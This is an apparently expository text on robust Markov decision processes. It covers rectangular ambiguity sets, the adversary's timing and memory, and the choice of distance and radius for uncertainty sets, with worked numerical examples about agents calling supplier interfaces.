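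$$V=\gamma\,\Big(\max_x\min_p q+\gamma V\Big)$$

Setting x = ½ makes q equal ½ for every p, and any other x lets the adversary push q below ½. So V = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.9V), which gives V ≈ 2.37. The value would be the same if an adversary could change the working interface between attempts.

In the (s,a)-rectangular extension, each interface's outcome is chosen separately, so the extension contains a kernel under which A and B both fail. Under that kernel no attempt succeeds, so V = γ²V and the value is 0.

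| Possible environments | Robust value | Loss from the row above | Reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working interface known | 4.74 | – | – |
| One works, fixed but unknown | 4.29 | 0.45 | The first attempt is a guess |
| All mixtures of these two | 2.37 | 1.92 | The agent may be unable to learn |
| Each interface varies separately | 0 | 2.37 | Price of (s,a)-rectangularity |

Strictly, only the last loss comes from rectangularity. The two-kernel set is already s-rectangular, because the transitions are uncertain in only one state. The loss of 1.92 comes from making the set convex. A planner who runs a standard s-rectangular algorithm on the two-kernel set still incurs this loss, because the robust Bellman equation has the same solution for a set and its convex hull. Going straight from the two-kernel set to the (s,a)-extension loses the full 4.29.

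The (s,a)-extension also makes the result useless for choosing a policy. Every policy has a robust value of 0, so an algorithm that compares policies by robust value can't rank the coin flip above always using A. If B is the interface that works, an agent that always uses A never saves a record.

The fast budget-based algorithms can have the same problem. Suppose the nominal kernel gives each interface a success probability of ½, and the planner measures distance with the 1-norm. Raising a probability by ½ uses as much of the budget as lowering it by ½, so a budget large enough to allow "A works and B fails" also allows "both fail", and the robust value is again 0.

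### Ties between states

S-rectangularity doesn't lower the robust value when only one state is uncertain, but it can lower it a lot when many states share a cause. Suppose the agent handles its 40 types of record in a fixed rotation, and the same interface works for all of them. The agent then learns from one attempt which interface to use for every type, so the robust value is still 4.29.

In the s-rectangular extension, a different interface may work for each type. The agent must then guess on its first attempt at each type, so it loses half of each of its first 40 possible rewards. Because of discounting, those rewards make up more than 99.9 per cent of the total. The robust value falls to about 2.37, even for an agent that remembers everything, and the price of s-rectangularity is about 1.92.

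The designer can avoid most of these losses by changing the states. Suppose the state includes a variable that can be "unknown", "A works" or "B works". After the first attempt, the variable identifies the working interface, and the transitions are no longer uncertain. With an s-rectangular set over these new states, the robust value is 4.29. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the first attempt fails in the worst case but every later one succeeds, which gives 0.81 × 4.74 ≈ 3.84. One such variable is enough for 40 types of record.

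This works only if the working interface is fixed and one failure proves that the other interface works. If timeouts can also cause failures, the state needs to record how strong the evidence is for each interface. If the supplier can change the interface again, the variable can become out of date.

### Why general sets are hard

A planner who keeps ties between states may be unable to compute even the worst case of one fixed policy. Grand-Clément proves this by adapting an argument by Joel Goh and coauthors. It turns a well-known hard problem into a policy evaluation. Given a network of n points joined by one-way roads, the Hamiltonian-cycle problem asks whether some round trip visits every point exactly once. The construction works as follows:

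1. Make each point a state. There is only one action, so there is only one policy.
2. Pay a reward of 1 whenever the process is in the starting state and 0 elsewhere. The adversary therefore wants to delay each return to the start.
3. Let the ambiguity set contain every kernel that follows the roads and in which the probabilities of entering each state also add up to 1. This last condition ties the states together.
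4. Because of that condition, the average time to return to the start is at most n steps. For a given average, discounting makes the return lowest when every trip takes the same time. The adversary therefore can't push the return below 1/(1 − γⁿ).
5. The adversary reaches that bound only if every trip takes exactly n steps, which is possible only if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

For five points and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 1/(1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 2.44. The network has a Hamiltonian cycle if the policy's worst case equals this bound, and has none if the worst case is higher. A fast method for evaluating policies on all such sets would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian-cycle problem, which has no known fast general method. In this sense, the evaluation is NP-hard. The set in this proof is convex and has linear constraints, so these two properties are not enough to make evaluation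 easy.

Without the condition on entering probabilities, the set would be s-rectangular and the worst case would be easy to find. For instance, the adversary could send the process into a loop that never returns to the start.

The problem is NP-hard in general, but many tied sets are easier. For the two-kernel set of the 40 record types, the planner can evaluate a stationary policy under both kernels and take the lower result. Finding the best policy is harder because the best policy may depend on the history. Grand-Clément shows that a policy can get as close as desired to the optimum by using the history for a limited number of steps and then ignoring it. The number of steps grows with the required accuracy.

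### Whether rectangularity is only a convenience

Several converse theorems in Grand-Clément's 2026 notes are evidence that rectangularity is more than a convenient assumption, and that better algorithms will not make it unnecessary. The theorems concern uniformly optimal policies, which are best for every probability distribution over starting states at once.

An example adapted from the notes shows how a tie can rule out such a policy. An agent handles one job, either an invoice or an address. Let p be the probability that the supplier has moved to a new interface. The agent sends invoices in the old format, which earns 1 if the supplier hasn't moved and 0 if it has. It can leave an address to staff, which earns 0, or send it in the new format, which earns 1 if the supplier has moved and −1 if it hasn't.

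If the job is certain to be an address, the agent should leave it to staff, because sending it could lose 1. If an invoice and an address are equally likely, always leaving addresses to staff guarantees only 0, since the supplier may have moved. Sending half of the addresses in the new format guarantees ¼ for every p:

$$\tfrac12\Big[(1-p)+\tfrac12(2p-1)\Big]=\tfrac14$$

Sending addresses is a hedge because it succeeds in the environment where invoices fail. The best way to handle an address therefore depends on how likely the job was to be an invoice. If the adversary could choose p separately for the two jobs, the hedge would stop working and the robust value would be 0.

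The theorems show that some conflict of this kind exists for every set that isn't rectangular. They assume a closed set and, for the first two, at least two states and two actions:

- If the set is convex, a uniformly optimal policy exists for every reward function and discount factor exactly when the set is s-rectangular. Allowing policies to use memory doesn't change this.
- A deterministic uniformly optimal policy exists for every reward function and discount factor exactly when the set's convex hull is (s,a)-rectangular. The convex hull is the set together with all weighted averages of its kernels.
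- The robust Bellman equation gives the right value over the convex hull for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor exactly when the convex hull is s-rectangular.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, asked the same question about evaluating a fixed policy. They found that a Bellman equation works in general only for s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular models.

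The proofs depend on whether a single kernel in the set can be the worst one in every state at once. If a convex set isn't rectangular, it lacks some kernel that combines parts of the kernels it contains. A geometric argument then gives a reward function for which the missing kernel is worse than any in the set. With those rewards, the Bellman equation uses a kernel that the planner has excluded, so the value it gives is too low.

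The theorems cover every reward function, which limits what they imply for one agent. A designer usually has one reward function, and a non-rectangular set may cause no trouble with it. Grand-Clément and colleagues identify several non-rectangular models, including one that builds all transitions from a few shared factors, for which the Bellman equation works whenever rewards don't depend on the next state. But for each such set they can construct a rectangular set that gives the same results, so keeping the ties between transitions doesn't raise the robust value. They don't claim that other sets are impossible to solve, and approximation methods and algorithms for particular structures remain available.

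Uniform optimality matters less if the agent can see its starting state and the planner only needs the best guarantee for each starting state separately. Grand-Clément shows that, for any ambiguity set, some policy, possibly with memory, is then optimal from every individual starting state. The theorems explain why planners use rectangular sets, but they give no evidence that the parts of a real environment vary independently, as those sets assume.

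The planner can check whether rectangularity has lowered the best guaranteed return for a particular agent. For a convex s-rectangular extension, the solution includes a policy and a kernel, where the kernel is the worst one for the policy and the policy is the best one for the kernel. If that kernel belongs to the original tied set, rectangularity has not lowered the best guaranteed return, because the adversary could have chosen the same kernel with the ties in place, and no policy does better against it.

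If the worst kernel lies outside the original set, the planner can still bound the loss, because the best return under any kernel in the original set is an upper bound on that set's robust value. The same check works for (s,a)-extensions. In the two-interface example, the worst kernel makes both interfaces fail, which the planner has ruled out. The kernel with p = ½ belongs to the convex set and allows a return of at most 2.37, so the loss from (s,a)-rectangularity for that set is at most 2.37, which is also its exact value.

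## Deciding when the environment may change and what it can react to

In the standard robust MDP, the adversary picks one kernel before the agent starts and keeps it for the whole run. Some environments behave this way, but a supplier can release a new version while the agent is working, and a trading partner can respond to each offer as it arrives. The planner has to decide whether the kernel may change during a run and what the adversary knows when it does. The answers determine whether rectangularity describes the environment accurately or only approximates it.

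### Three moments at which the adversary can choose

Grand-Clément studies an adversary that chooses transitions afresh at every step, always from the same ambiguity set 𝒫, and remembers all earlier states and actions. It can choose at one of three moments:

- After seeing the state and the action. The adversary picks a single next-state distribution from 𝒫_sa.
- After seeing the state but before the action. It has to commit to a distribution for every available action, as one list from 𝒫_s.
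- Before seeing the state. It has to commit to a whole kernel from 𝒫, knowing only what happened up to the previous action.

Every environment responds to the agent's action, but the planner has to ask whether the rule for responding can still change once the action is known. For example, a server that rejects malformed calls checks each call against a rule set beforehand, whereas a trader who sees an offer and then decides how hard to bargain chooses the rule afterwards.

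An adversary that chooses later has more information, so the robust value falls or stays the same. In the two-interface example, the guarantee was 4.29 when the working interface was fixed and 2.37 when it could change before each attempt. If the adversary sees which interface the agent has chosen, it makes the other one work, and the guarantee is 0. The (s,a)-extension represents this case with a kernel under which both interfaces fail, because whichever one the agent chooses fails, even though the other works at that moment.

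### Why ties between states stop mattering

Let κ be the adversary's rule for choosing transitions at each step. For an adversary that sees the action, Grand-Clément proves that any closed set 𝒫 satisfies

$$\sup_{\pi}\,\inf_{\kappa}\,R(\pi,\kappa)=\max_{\pi\ \text{stationary}}\;\min_{P\in\mathrm{Rec}_{sa}(\mathcal{P})}R(\pi,P)$$

The left side allows policies with memory and kernels that change at every step. The right side needs only stationary policies and fixed kernels from the (s,a)-rectangular extension. For an adversary that sees the state but not the action, the same equation holds with the s-rectangular extension. The argument runs as follows:

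1. An adversary that has seen s and a picks from 𝒫_sa and nothing else. The original set therefore matters only through these smaller sets, which are the same for 𝒫 and its extension.
2. Against a stationary policy, the adversary again faces an ordinary MDP, here with the pairs (s,a) as states. Its best response can therefore be one fixed kernel in the extension.
3. The robust Bellman equation gives a value for each state and a stationary policy. Whatever has happened before, no permitted pick can push this policy's reward plus the discounted next value below the value of the current state. Applying this at every step shows that the policy guarantees the Bellman value.
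4. A policy with memory can't guarantee more, because the adversary knows the policy and the history and can respond to whatever the policy does at that point.

The 40 record types that share an interface illustrate the reason. The planner had ruled out mixtures of the old and new versions, but the agent handles one record at a time. If the supplier can switch versions between any two calls, the agent can get the old version whenever it sends an invoice and the new one whenever it sends an address. Over a run, this is the same as one of the excluded mixtures.

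The rectangular extension is the correct model for such an environment, and its lower robust value is not overly conservative. This is close to the idea's original purpose. Wang and colleagues point out that rectangularity first described the adversary's ability to vary its choices over time, and only later a restriction on the shape of the set.

Learning has no value against this adversary, since what the agent learns at one step may be false at the next. According to Grand-Clément, if the s-rectangular extension isn't convex, a stationary policy is still optimal against a changing kernel, but an agent with memory may do better against a fixed one. The two-interface set is such a case.

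All this assumes that the kernel can change to any other kernel in the ambiguity set between any two steps. Few services change that freely, so a planner who relies on the theorems should have a reason to believe the assumption holds.

Some environments vary at random rather than adversarially. Suppose a service's success probability is 0.9 or 0.6 with equal chance, drawn again for every call and hidden from the agent. Grand-Clément shows that the return then depends only on the average kernel, so the planner can use 0.75, and the ambiguity set only has to cover uncertainty about that average. Using the average doesn't work if the probability is drawn once per deployment, because the agent can learn which value it got.

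### A fixed guarantee that a changing kernel breaks

Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much can depend on the assumption that the kernel stays fixed. It has two states and a single action, so the agent has no decisions to make. Think of the states as two servers that can host the agent's session. The agent earns 1 at each step in which the session stays where it is, and 0 when it moves. The two basic kernels are

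$$P^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad P^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Rows stand for the current server and columns for the next one. P¹ sends every session to server 1, and P² sends every session to server 2. The ambiguity set contains both kernels and all their weighted averages. The session starts on server 1.

Suppose first that the kernel is fixed, with weight λ on P¹. The session then lands on server 1 with probability λ at every step. It stays put with probability λ at the first step, and with probability λ² + (1 − λ)² at each later one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later steps have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the return is

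$$\lambda+9\big[\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\big]$$

The lowest value is about 4.99, at λ = 17/36. If the adversary uses P² at even steps and P¹ at odd steps, the session moves at every step and the return is 0.

Every kernel in the alternating sequence belongs to the set, yet the return is far below the robust value for fixed kernels. When the planner assumes a fixed environment, a robust policy's guarantee therefore holds only if the true kernel belongs to the set and stays the same for the whole run.

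The s-rectangular extension contains a kernel that always swaps the servers, with its first row from P² and its second from P¹. This kernel also gives a return of 0. Solving the robust Bellman equation gives 0, which is too pessimistic if the kernel is fixed but correct if it can alternate.

### An adversary that has to guess the state

In the server example, the adversary does this damage even if it has to choose before seeing the state, because it knows where the session starts and each kernel it uses sends the session to a known server. If a coin flip decided the starting server, the adversary would have to guess once, and the agent would earn ½ on average at the first step. An adversary that saw the state would still keep the return at 0.

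An adversary that chooses before the state is known generally has to work with probabilities for which state the agent is in. Grand-Clément shows that the adversary's problem then resembles a partially observable MDP, in which a decision maker acts without seeing the full state. If 𝒫 is s-rectangular, not knowing the state is no disadvantage, because the adversary can choose separately for each state in advance.

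If 𝒫 is not s-rectangular, the agent may gain by changing its behaviour over time. In one small example with a discount factor of ½, the best stationary policy guarantees 0.3. A policy that uses different action probabilities at the first step guarantees 0.3125, because that is the only step at which the adversary is unsure of the state. The gain is small, and few planners will have good evidence that their environment's information is limited in exactly this way. Assuming that the adversary sees the state is simpler and gives a valid lower bound.

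### What the agent and the environment each remember

Wang and colleagues organize the same question by what the agent and the adversary can remember. Each can be history-dependent, stationary (called "time-homogeneous" in the paper) or Markov. A Markov player can use the current state and the time, but not the earlier history. The two players can be of different types, which gives nine combinations, and Wang and colleagues ask in which of them the robust Bellman equation gives the best guaranteed value.

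For s-rectangular sets, it always does so when the agent's memory is no richer than the adversary's. This covers six of the nine cases, and the table shows the other three. A "schedule" means that the adversary can vary the kernel with time but can't react to past events.

| Ambiguity set and agent | Agent with memory, fixed kernel | Agent with a clock, fixed kernel | Agent with memory, kernel on a schedule |
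|---|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| s-rectangular and convex, agent may randomize | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| s-rectangular, not convex, agent may randomize | Can be too low | Can be too low | Correct |
| s-rectangular, agent may not randomize | Can be too low | Can be too low | Can be too low |

The Bellman value is a lower bound in every case, so any error is a cautious underestimate. Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to the agent's ability to learn about the adversary or to exploit the adversary's lack of memory.

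If the environment stays fixed, an agent can sometimes guarantee more than the Bellman value just by keeping track of time. In one example, the agent wants to reach a good state and avoid a bad one, and both states are permanent. Under one kernel, the first action does nothing and the second may lead to the good state. Under the other, the first action leads to the good or the bad state with equal probability, and the second can only do harm. With a discount factor of 0.8, the Bellman value is 1. An agent that tries the first action, then the second, and then settles on a fixed random mixture guarantees 1.2 against either kernel. If the environment could change between the two attempts, it could make the first action useless and then the second harmful.

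In another example, the agent isn't allowed to randomize, for instance because its operator has to justify each decision. It can instead base its choice on an earlier chance event. With a discount factor of 0.9, this raises the guarantee from −3.84 to 0, provided that the environment can't react to the event.

Wang and colleagues also propose a general policy for an environment that stays fixed. The agent first tries every action in every state a set number of times, then estimates the kernel and follows the ordinary optimal policy for that estimate. They prove that this policy's average loss per step goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

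The result is far from usable in practice. The exploration phase lasts 1/√(1 − γ) steps, and the number of samples per state-action pair is that length divided by 8ZD³Aᴰ, rounded down, where Z is the number of pairs, A the number of actions, and D a bound on the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. With 10 states, 2 actions and D = 3, the divisor is 34,560, so the agent collects at least one sample per pair only if γ is within about a billionth of 1. The proof also assumes that the agent can always get back to every state, so it doesn't cover environments where exploration can do permanent damage.

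### Whether the environment sees the action

Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces*, separate adversaries that know the agent's current action from those that don't. They write the next state as a known function f of the state x, the action a and a random disturbance W. The adversary chooses the distribution of W from a set 𝒲. If it is "current-action-aware", the Bellman equation is

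$$u(x)=\max_a\Big\{r(x,a)+\gamma\min_{\psi\in\mathcal{W}}\mathbb{E}_{W\sim\psi}\big[u(f(x,a,W))\big]\Big\}$$

The minimum comes after the action, so each action can meet a different disturbance. If the adversary is "current-action-unaware", one distribution has to serve for all actions:

$$u(x)=\max_{\phi}\;\min_{\psi\in\mathcal{W}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\phi,\,W\sim\psi}\big[r(x,a)+\gamma\,u(f(x,a,W))\big]$$

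Here φ gives the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. As with other s-rectangular models, the agent may need to randomize.

Ordering stock illustrates the difference. In their earlier paper on robust reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues describe an adversary that controls customer demand. An aware adversary can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one. Suppose the shop orders 10 or 20 units, demand is 10 or 20, and each unit of mismatch costs 1. The shop loses 10 every time against the aware adversary. If demand can't depend on today's order, the shop can limit its expected loss to 5 by choosing the order with a coin flip. Customers don't see the order before deciding what to buy, so a shop that plans for the aware adversary is preparing for something that can't happen.

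The stochastic control paper applies the same reasoning to two other settings. A large trade can move the market against the trader, so an aware adversary is reasonable for managing a portfolio. In a workshop that makes goods to order, the time between incoming jobs shouldn't depend on how fast the manager chooses to work.

Awareness makes no difference if the same distribution is worst for every action. In the workshop, shorter gaps mean longer waits at any working speed, so both equations give the same value if the set contains one distribution that makes the gaps as short as possible. The planner can check for this by comparing the actions' worst distributions in each state.

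Data requirements give little reason to prefer either version. For sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, Wang and colleagues show that the error in the estimated value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for both versions, where n is the number of observed disturbances. For unaware adversaries, their proof requires a finite number of actions. The unaware version can, however, be harder to optimize.

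### Matching the model to the deployment

The table applies these distinctions to three common situations.

| Situation | Suitable adversary | Policy to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Interface version fixed for each deployment | Picks one kernel from the tied set and keeps it | One that tests early and remembers the result |
| Service that changes weekly | Changes the kernel, but rarely | One that learns and notices when its knowledge is out of date |
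| Counterparty that answers each move | Chooses after seeing the action | Stationary and deterministic |

For a fixed version, a rectangular set ignores the agent's ability to learn, unless the state records what the agent has found out. The planner should make sure the version is fixed, for example by pinning it in the contract or software configuration. Otherwise the robust value has the same weakness as the 4.99 in the server example.

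A service that changes weekly lies between the two models. Allowing a change at every step gives a valid lower bound because it includes all slower schedules, but the bound can be very loose. Suppose the working interface changes at most once every 100 attempts. In the long run, an agent that switches after each failure then fails at most about once in 100 attempts, while an agent that chooses by coin flip fails half the time. If the interface could change after every attempt, the agent that switches could fail every time. The best policy for slow change can therefore be the worst for fast change, so the planner needs evidence of how often changes occur.

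The discount factor helps to judge whether a change is rare enough to ignore within a run. With γ = 0.9, steps more than 50 ahead carry about 0.5 per cent of the total weight. If the agent takes 1,000 steps a week and there is one release a week, equally likely at any step, the chance of a release in the next 50 steps is 5 per cent. The planner can then treat the kernel as fixed for most purposes and have the agent retest the interface after each release.

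Grand-Clément also describes a model called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", in which the kernel may depart from the nominal one at most k times in a run. The planner adds the number of departures so far to the state. The model suits brief faults better than new versions, because a new version counts as another departure at every step it stays in force. The agent also has to know how many departures have occurred, which the next state alone usually doesn't reveal.

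The (s,a)-rectangular set is the natural choice for a counterparty that replies to each move. The set 𝒫_sa then contains the possible replies to action a. Grand-Clément shows that this model is equivalent to a game in which the players take turns. A convex s-rectangular set corresponds to a game with simultaneous moves, such as a sealed-bid auction. Randomizing can help the agent in a simultaneous game, but only if the other side must commit before it sees which action was drawn.

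Counterparties may also remember what the agent has done. Wang and colleagues give the example of a bidding agent trained in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, then moved to auctions where the winner pays its own bid. Competitors there may respond to the agent's past bids. Wang and colleagues recommend a history-dependent adversary as a manageable approximation. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary's memory doesn't lower the robust value, but the set must still contain every reply the competitors might make, including those they adopt only after adapting to the agent's whole policy.

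## Choosing the distance and the size of the set

Once a planner has decided which transitions can vary independently and when they can change, each state-action pair still needs limits on its next-state distribution. The usual choice is a ball, which contains every distribution p within a given distance D of the nominal distribution p̄:

$$\mathcal{P}_{sa}=\{p:\ D(p,\bar p_{sa})\le\text{radius}\}$$

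The distance determines what kinds of change the ball contains, and the radius determines how large they can be. Standard formulas give a radius for estimation error, but the planner needs other evidence to choose one for changes that haven't happened yet.

### Four ways to measure a change

The table lists four common distances. The sums run over the possible next states.

| Distance | Formula | Kind of change it suits | Finding the worst distribution |
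|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Σ ∣p − p̄∣ | A share of the transitions go somewhere else, possibly anywhere | Sort the next states by value |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | Σ p log(p/p̄) | Known outcomes become more or less frequent | Search over one number |
| Chi-squared | Σ (p − p̄)²/p̄ | The same, but large relative increases cost more | Search over one number |
| Wasserstein | Lowest total of probability moved × distance moved | Outcomes drift to similar ones | Search over one number, comparing all pairs of states at each try |

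Total variation is half the L1 distance, so an L1 radius of 0.2 is a total variation radius of 0.1. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition, but Ou and Bi call the L1 distance itself "variation distance". A planner who copies a radius from a paper should check which distance the paper uses.

To use the Wasserstein distance, the designer must also specify how far apart any two states are. This is easy for delays, prices or stock levels, but much harder for states such as "saved" and "damaged", where the designer has to invent a number. If every pair of different states is 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation.

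### The same update under each distance

Suppose an action leads to three next states with nominal probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and values (10, 5, 0). The expected next value is 8. With an L1 ball of radius 0.2, the adversary finds the worst distribution as follows:

1. Sort the next states by value.
2. Take half the radius, 0.1, from the probability of the best state. If that state had less than 0.1, the adversary would take the rest from the next best.
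3. Add the 0.1 to the worst state.

This gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and an expected value of 7. The amount of probability moved is only half the radius, because the L1 distance counts both the decrease and the increase.

The other distances look harder, because the adversary has to search over whole distributions for every state-action pair in every sweep. Chen and colleagues explain how duality, a standard technique in optimization, reduces this to a search over one number. For a KL ball of radius σ, the worst expected value is

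$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}-\lambda\sigma\Big\}$$

The worst distribution in a KL ball is the nominal one with each probability multiplied by e^(−V/λ) and the results rescaled to add up to 1. This changes every state's probability, not just those of the best and worst states. A KL ball needs a radius of about 0.046 to contain the distribution (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The worst distribution in that ball is roughly (0.570, 0.245, 0.184), with an expected value of about 6.93.

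For a chi-squared ball, if the radius is small enough that no probability would become negative, the worst value is

$$\text{mean}-\sqrt{\sigma\times\text{variance}}$$

Here the variance of the next value is 11, and the smallest radius that includes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is 0.114, so the worst value is 8 − √1.26 ≈ 6.88. Some papers divide by p instead of p̄, which gives 0.067 for the same change.

If the three states lie on a line with neighbours 1 apart, a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.2 lets the adversary move 0.2 of the probability from the best state to the middle one, or 0.1 from the best to the worst. Either move lowers the expected value to 7.

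The four sets give nearly the same answer here, but the L1, KL and chi-squared sets allow very different probabilities for rare outcomes. If an action has a nominal probability of 0.001 of causing a serious error, then with the radii above, the L1 set allows that probability to rise to 0.101, the KL set to 0.022 and the chi-squared set to 0.012. A radius that seems reasonable for common outcomes can therefore be far too large or too small for rare ones.

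### Outcomes that the nominal kernel leaves out

The differences are greatest for outcomes with a nominal probability of zero. For example, three outcomes might have nominal probabilities (0.8, 0.2, 0) and values (10, 5, −100), where the third outcome might be the deletion of a customer database. The nominal expected value is 9.

An L1 ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary move 0.05 of the probability from the first outcome to the third. The expected value is then 0.75 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 − 0.05 × 100 = 3.5.

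A KL ball never includes the third outcome, because giving it any probability makes the ratio p/p̄, and so the distance, infinite. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* that the adversary can put all the probability on the worst outcome the nominal kernel allows once the radius reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive nominal probability. In this example, the worst expected value reaches 5 at a radius of log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 and stays there for any larger radius. Even the largest possible KL ball thus gives a more optimistic guarantee than a small L1 ball.

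A chi-squared ball also excludes any distribution that gives a new outcome positive probability, if its formula divides by p̄. Ou and Bi describe this as a limitation of φ-divergences, the family of distances that includes KL and chi-squared, but their table of formulas contains exceptions. The reversed KL divergence, Σ p̄ log(p̄/p), and the chi-squared distance that divides by p both stay finite when an outcome is new. Under either one, the distribution (0.75, 0.2, 0.05) is only about 0.05 away from the nominal one. Balls built with these two distances instead exclude distributions in which an outcome that used to occur becomes impossible.

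Zero probabilities are common when the nominal kernel is estimated from frequencies in logs. If an outcome never occurred in 100 trials, its true probability could still be about 3 per cent, since the chance of 100 trials without it would be 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Yet every distribution in a KL ball around the raw frequencies gives that outcome zero probability.

The designer can give such outcomes a small nominal probability, but the result then depends on the value chosen. With a KL radius of 0.05, the adversary can raise a nominal probability of 0.001 to about 0.023, and one of 0.0001 to about 0.013, both below the 0.03 that the data can't rule out.

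L1 balls have the opposite problem. They allow transitions to states that can't follow the agent's action, such as a payment going out when the agent corrects an address. The designer should list the states that can follow each action and exclude all others from the ball.

A Wasserstein ball allows new outcomes but limits their probability according to their distance. If the deleted database is 10 away from the other two states and the radius is 0.1, the adversary can move at most 0.01 of the probability there, which lowers the expected value from 9 to 7.9. This figure is reliable only if the designer had a good reason for setting the distance to 10.

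### A radius for estimation error

For L1 balls, we can calculate how large the radius must be to contain the true kernel with a chosen probability. Suppose the logs contain n independent transitions from each state-action pair, and we accept a probability δ that the set misses the true kernel.

1. The L1 distance between the observed frequencies and the true distribution is twice the largest amount by which the frequencies overstate the probability of any group of next states.
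2. For one group, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, says that the frequencies overstate its probability by ψ/2 or more with a probability of at most exp(−nψ²/2).
3. With S states, there are 2^S groups for each of the SA state-action pairs. The probability that any of these errors occurs is at most SA · 2^S · exp(−nψ²/2).
4. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ψ gives the radius:

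$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}$$

In *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019) use this formula as the baseline their own methods should improve on.

With 10 states, 4 actions and 95 per cent confidence, the logarithm is log(40 × 1,024 / 0.05) ≈ 13.6. The radius is about 0.52 for n = 100 and 0.165 for n = 1,000. Since no two distributions are more than 2 apart, a state-action pair with six or fewer observations has a ball that contains every distribution.

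The radius depends heavily on the number of states because of the factor 2^S. With 1,000 states, 1,000 observations of each pair still give a radius of about 1.19. If the designer knows in advance that only three states can follow any action, 2³ replaces 2^S and the radius falls to about 0.16. The designer has to learn this limit from how the system works, because a transition that never appears in the logs may still be possible.

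### How small errors add up

An L1 radius of 0.165 allows the adversary to move only about 8 per cent of the probability at each step, but the losses accumulate. Russel and colleagues show that an L1 ball lowers the expected next value by at most half the radius times the span, which is the difference between the highest and lowest state values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, state values lie between 0 and 10. The loss can then build up as follows:

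1. At one step, the adversary lowers the expected next value by at most 0.165/2 × 10 ≈ 0.83.
2. Discounting reduces this to 0.74 in terms of the current state's value.
3. The same loss can occur at every later step. The discounted steps have a total weight of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the total loss is at most about 7.4.

A policy's robust value could therefore be up to 7.4 lower than its nominal return, on a scale where the maximum is 10, even after 40,000 observations. In general the bound is

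$$\frac{\gamma\,\psi}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the range of state values and the other from repetition over steps. With γ = 0.99, the same radius gives a bound of more than 800, which is uninformative because values only range from 0 to 100. Reducing the bound to 1 at γ = 0.9 would take a radius of about 0.022, which requires roughly 55,000 observations of each pair.

The actual loss is often much smaller than the bound. It reaches the bound only if the agent keeps encountering transitions where the adversary can replace the best possible state with the worst. The formula is useful for a rough check before collecting data, but a planner who has solved the robust MDP should use the computed difference between the nominal and robust values instead.

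### Bayesian sets and weighted distances

The radius formula allows for errors in every direction, but many of them don't affect the return. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019) bounds the difference between the robust guarantee and the best guarantee any deterministic policy could have at the same confidence. The difference is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest gap in expected value between two distributions in the same ball. So a large set can still give a good guarantee if its distributions have similar expected values.

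Their example has three outcomes with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The planner's beliefs correspond to having seen them 10, 10 and 1 times, which gives mean probabilities of about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.05 and an expected reward of 0.19. Most of the uncertainty is about how probability is split between the two good outcomes, which doesn't affect the reward, but an ordinary L1 ball must be wide enough to cover it. To contain the true distribution with 80 per cent probability, the ball must let the adversary move about 0.15 of the probability, including to the bad outcome, which lowers the guaranteed reward to about 0.

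A weighted L1 distance multiplies each state's change by a weight before adding them up:

$$\sum_{s'}w(s')\,|p(s')-\bar p(s')|\le\psi$$

In the example, the researchers give the bad outcome four times the weight of each good one. By the same calculation, only about 0.08 of the probability can then move to the bad outcome, and the guaranteed reward rises to about 0.09. An 80 per cent guarantee based only on the probability of the bad outcome would be about 0.15.

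For larger problems, Russel and colleagues make each weight proportional to the difference between the state's estimated value and a fixed reference value. They choose the radius after setting the weights, because a radius from the unweighted formula may no longer give the stated confidence. One method draws many kernels from the planner's posterior (its probabilities for the possible kernels given the data), measures their distances from the average kernel, and picks a radius that covers the required share of them.

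They tested the method on RiverSwim, a standard task in which the agent can collect a small reward downstream or swim against the current towards a large one. Each state-action pair had 100 samples. The table gives the guaranteed return at 95 per cent confidence. The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single probability. The Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds don't need a posterior.

| Method | Unweighted | Weighted |
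|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, L1 | 2,278 | 21,591 |
| Bayesian, L∞ | 2,210 | 17,943 |
| Hoeffding, L1 | 490 | 655 |
| Bernstein, L1 | 490 | 490 |
| Hoeffding, L∞ | 490 | 7,156 |

Weighting raised the Bayesian L1 guarantee more than ninefold. The repeated 490 is probably what the agent can earn by staying downstream. If so, the unweighted non-Bayesian sets were so large that the agent had no reason to swim. These figures are guarantees computed from the models and don't measure what the policies earned in the true environment.

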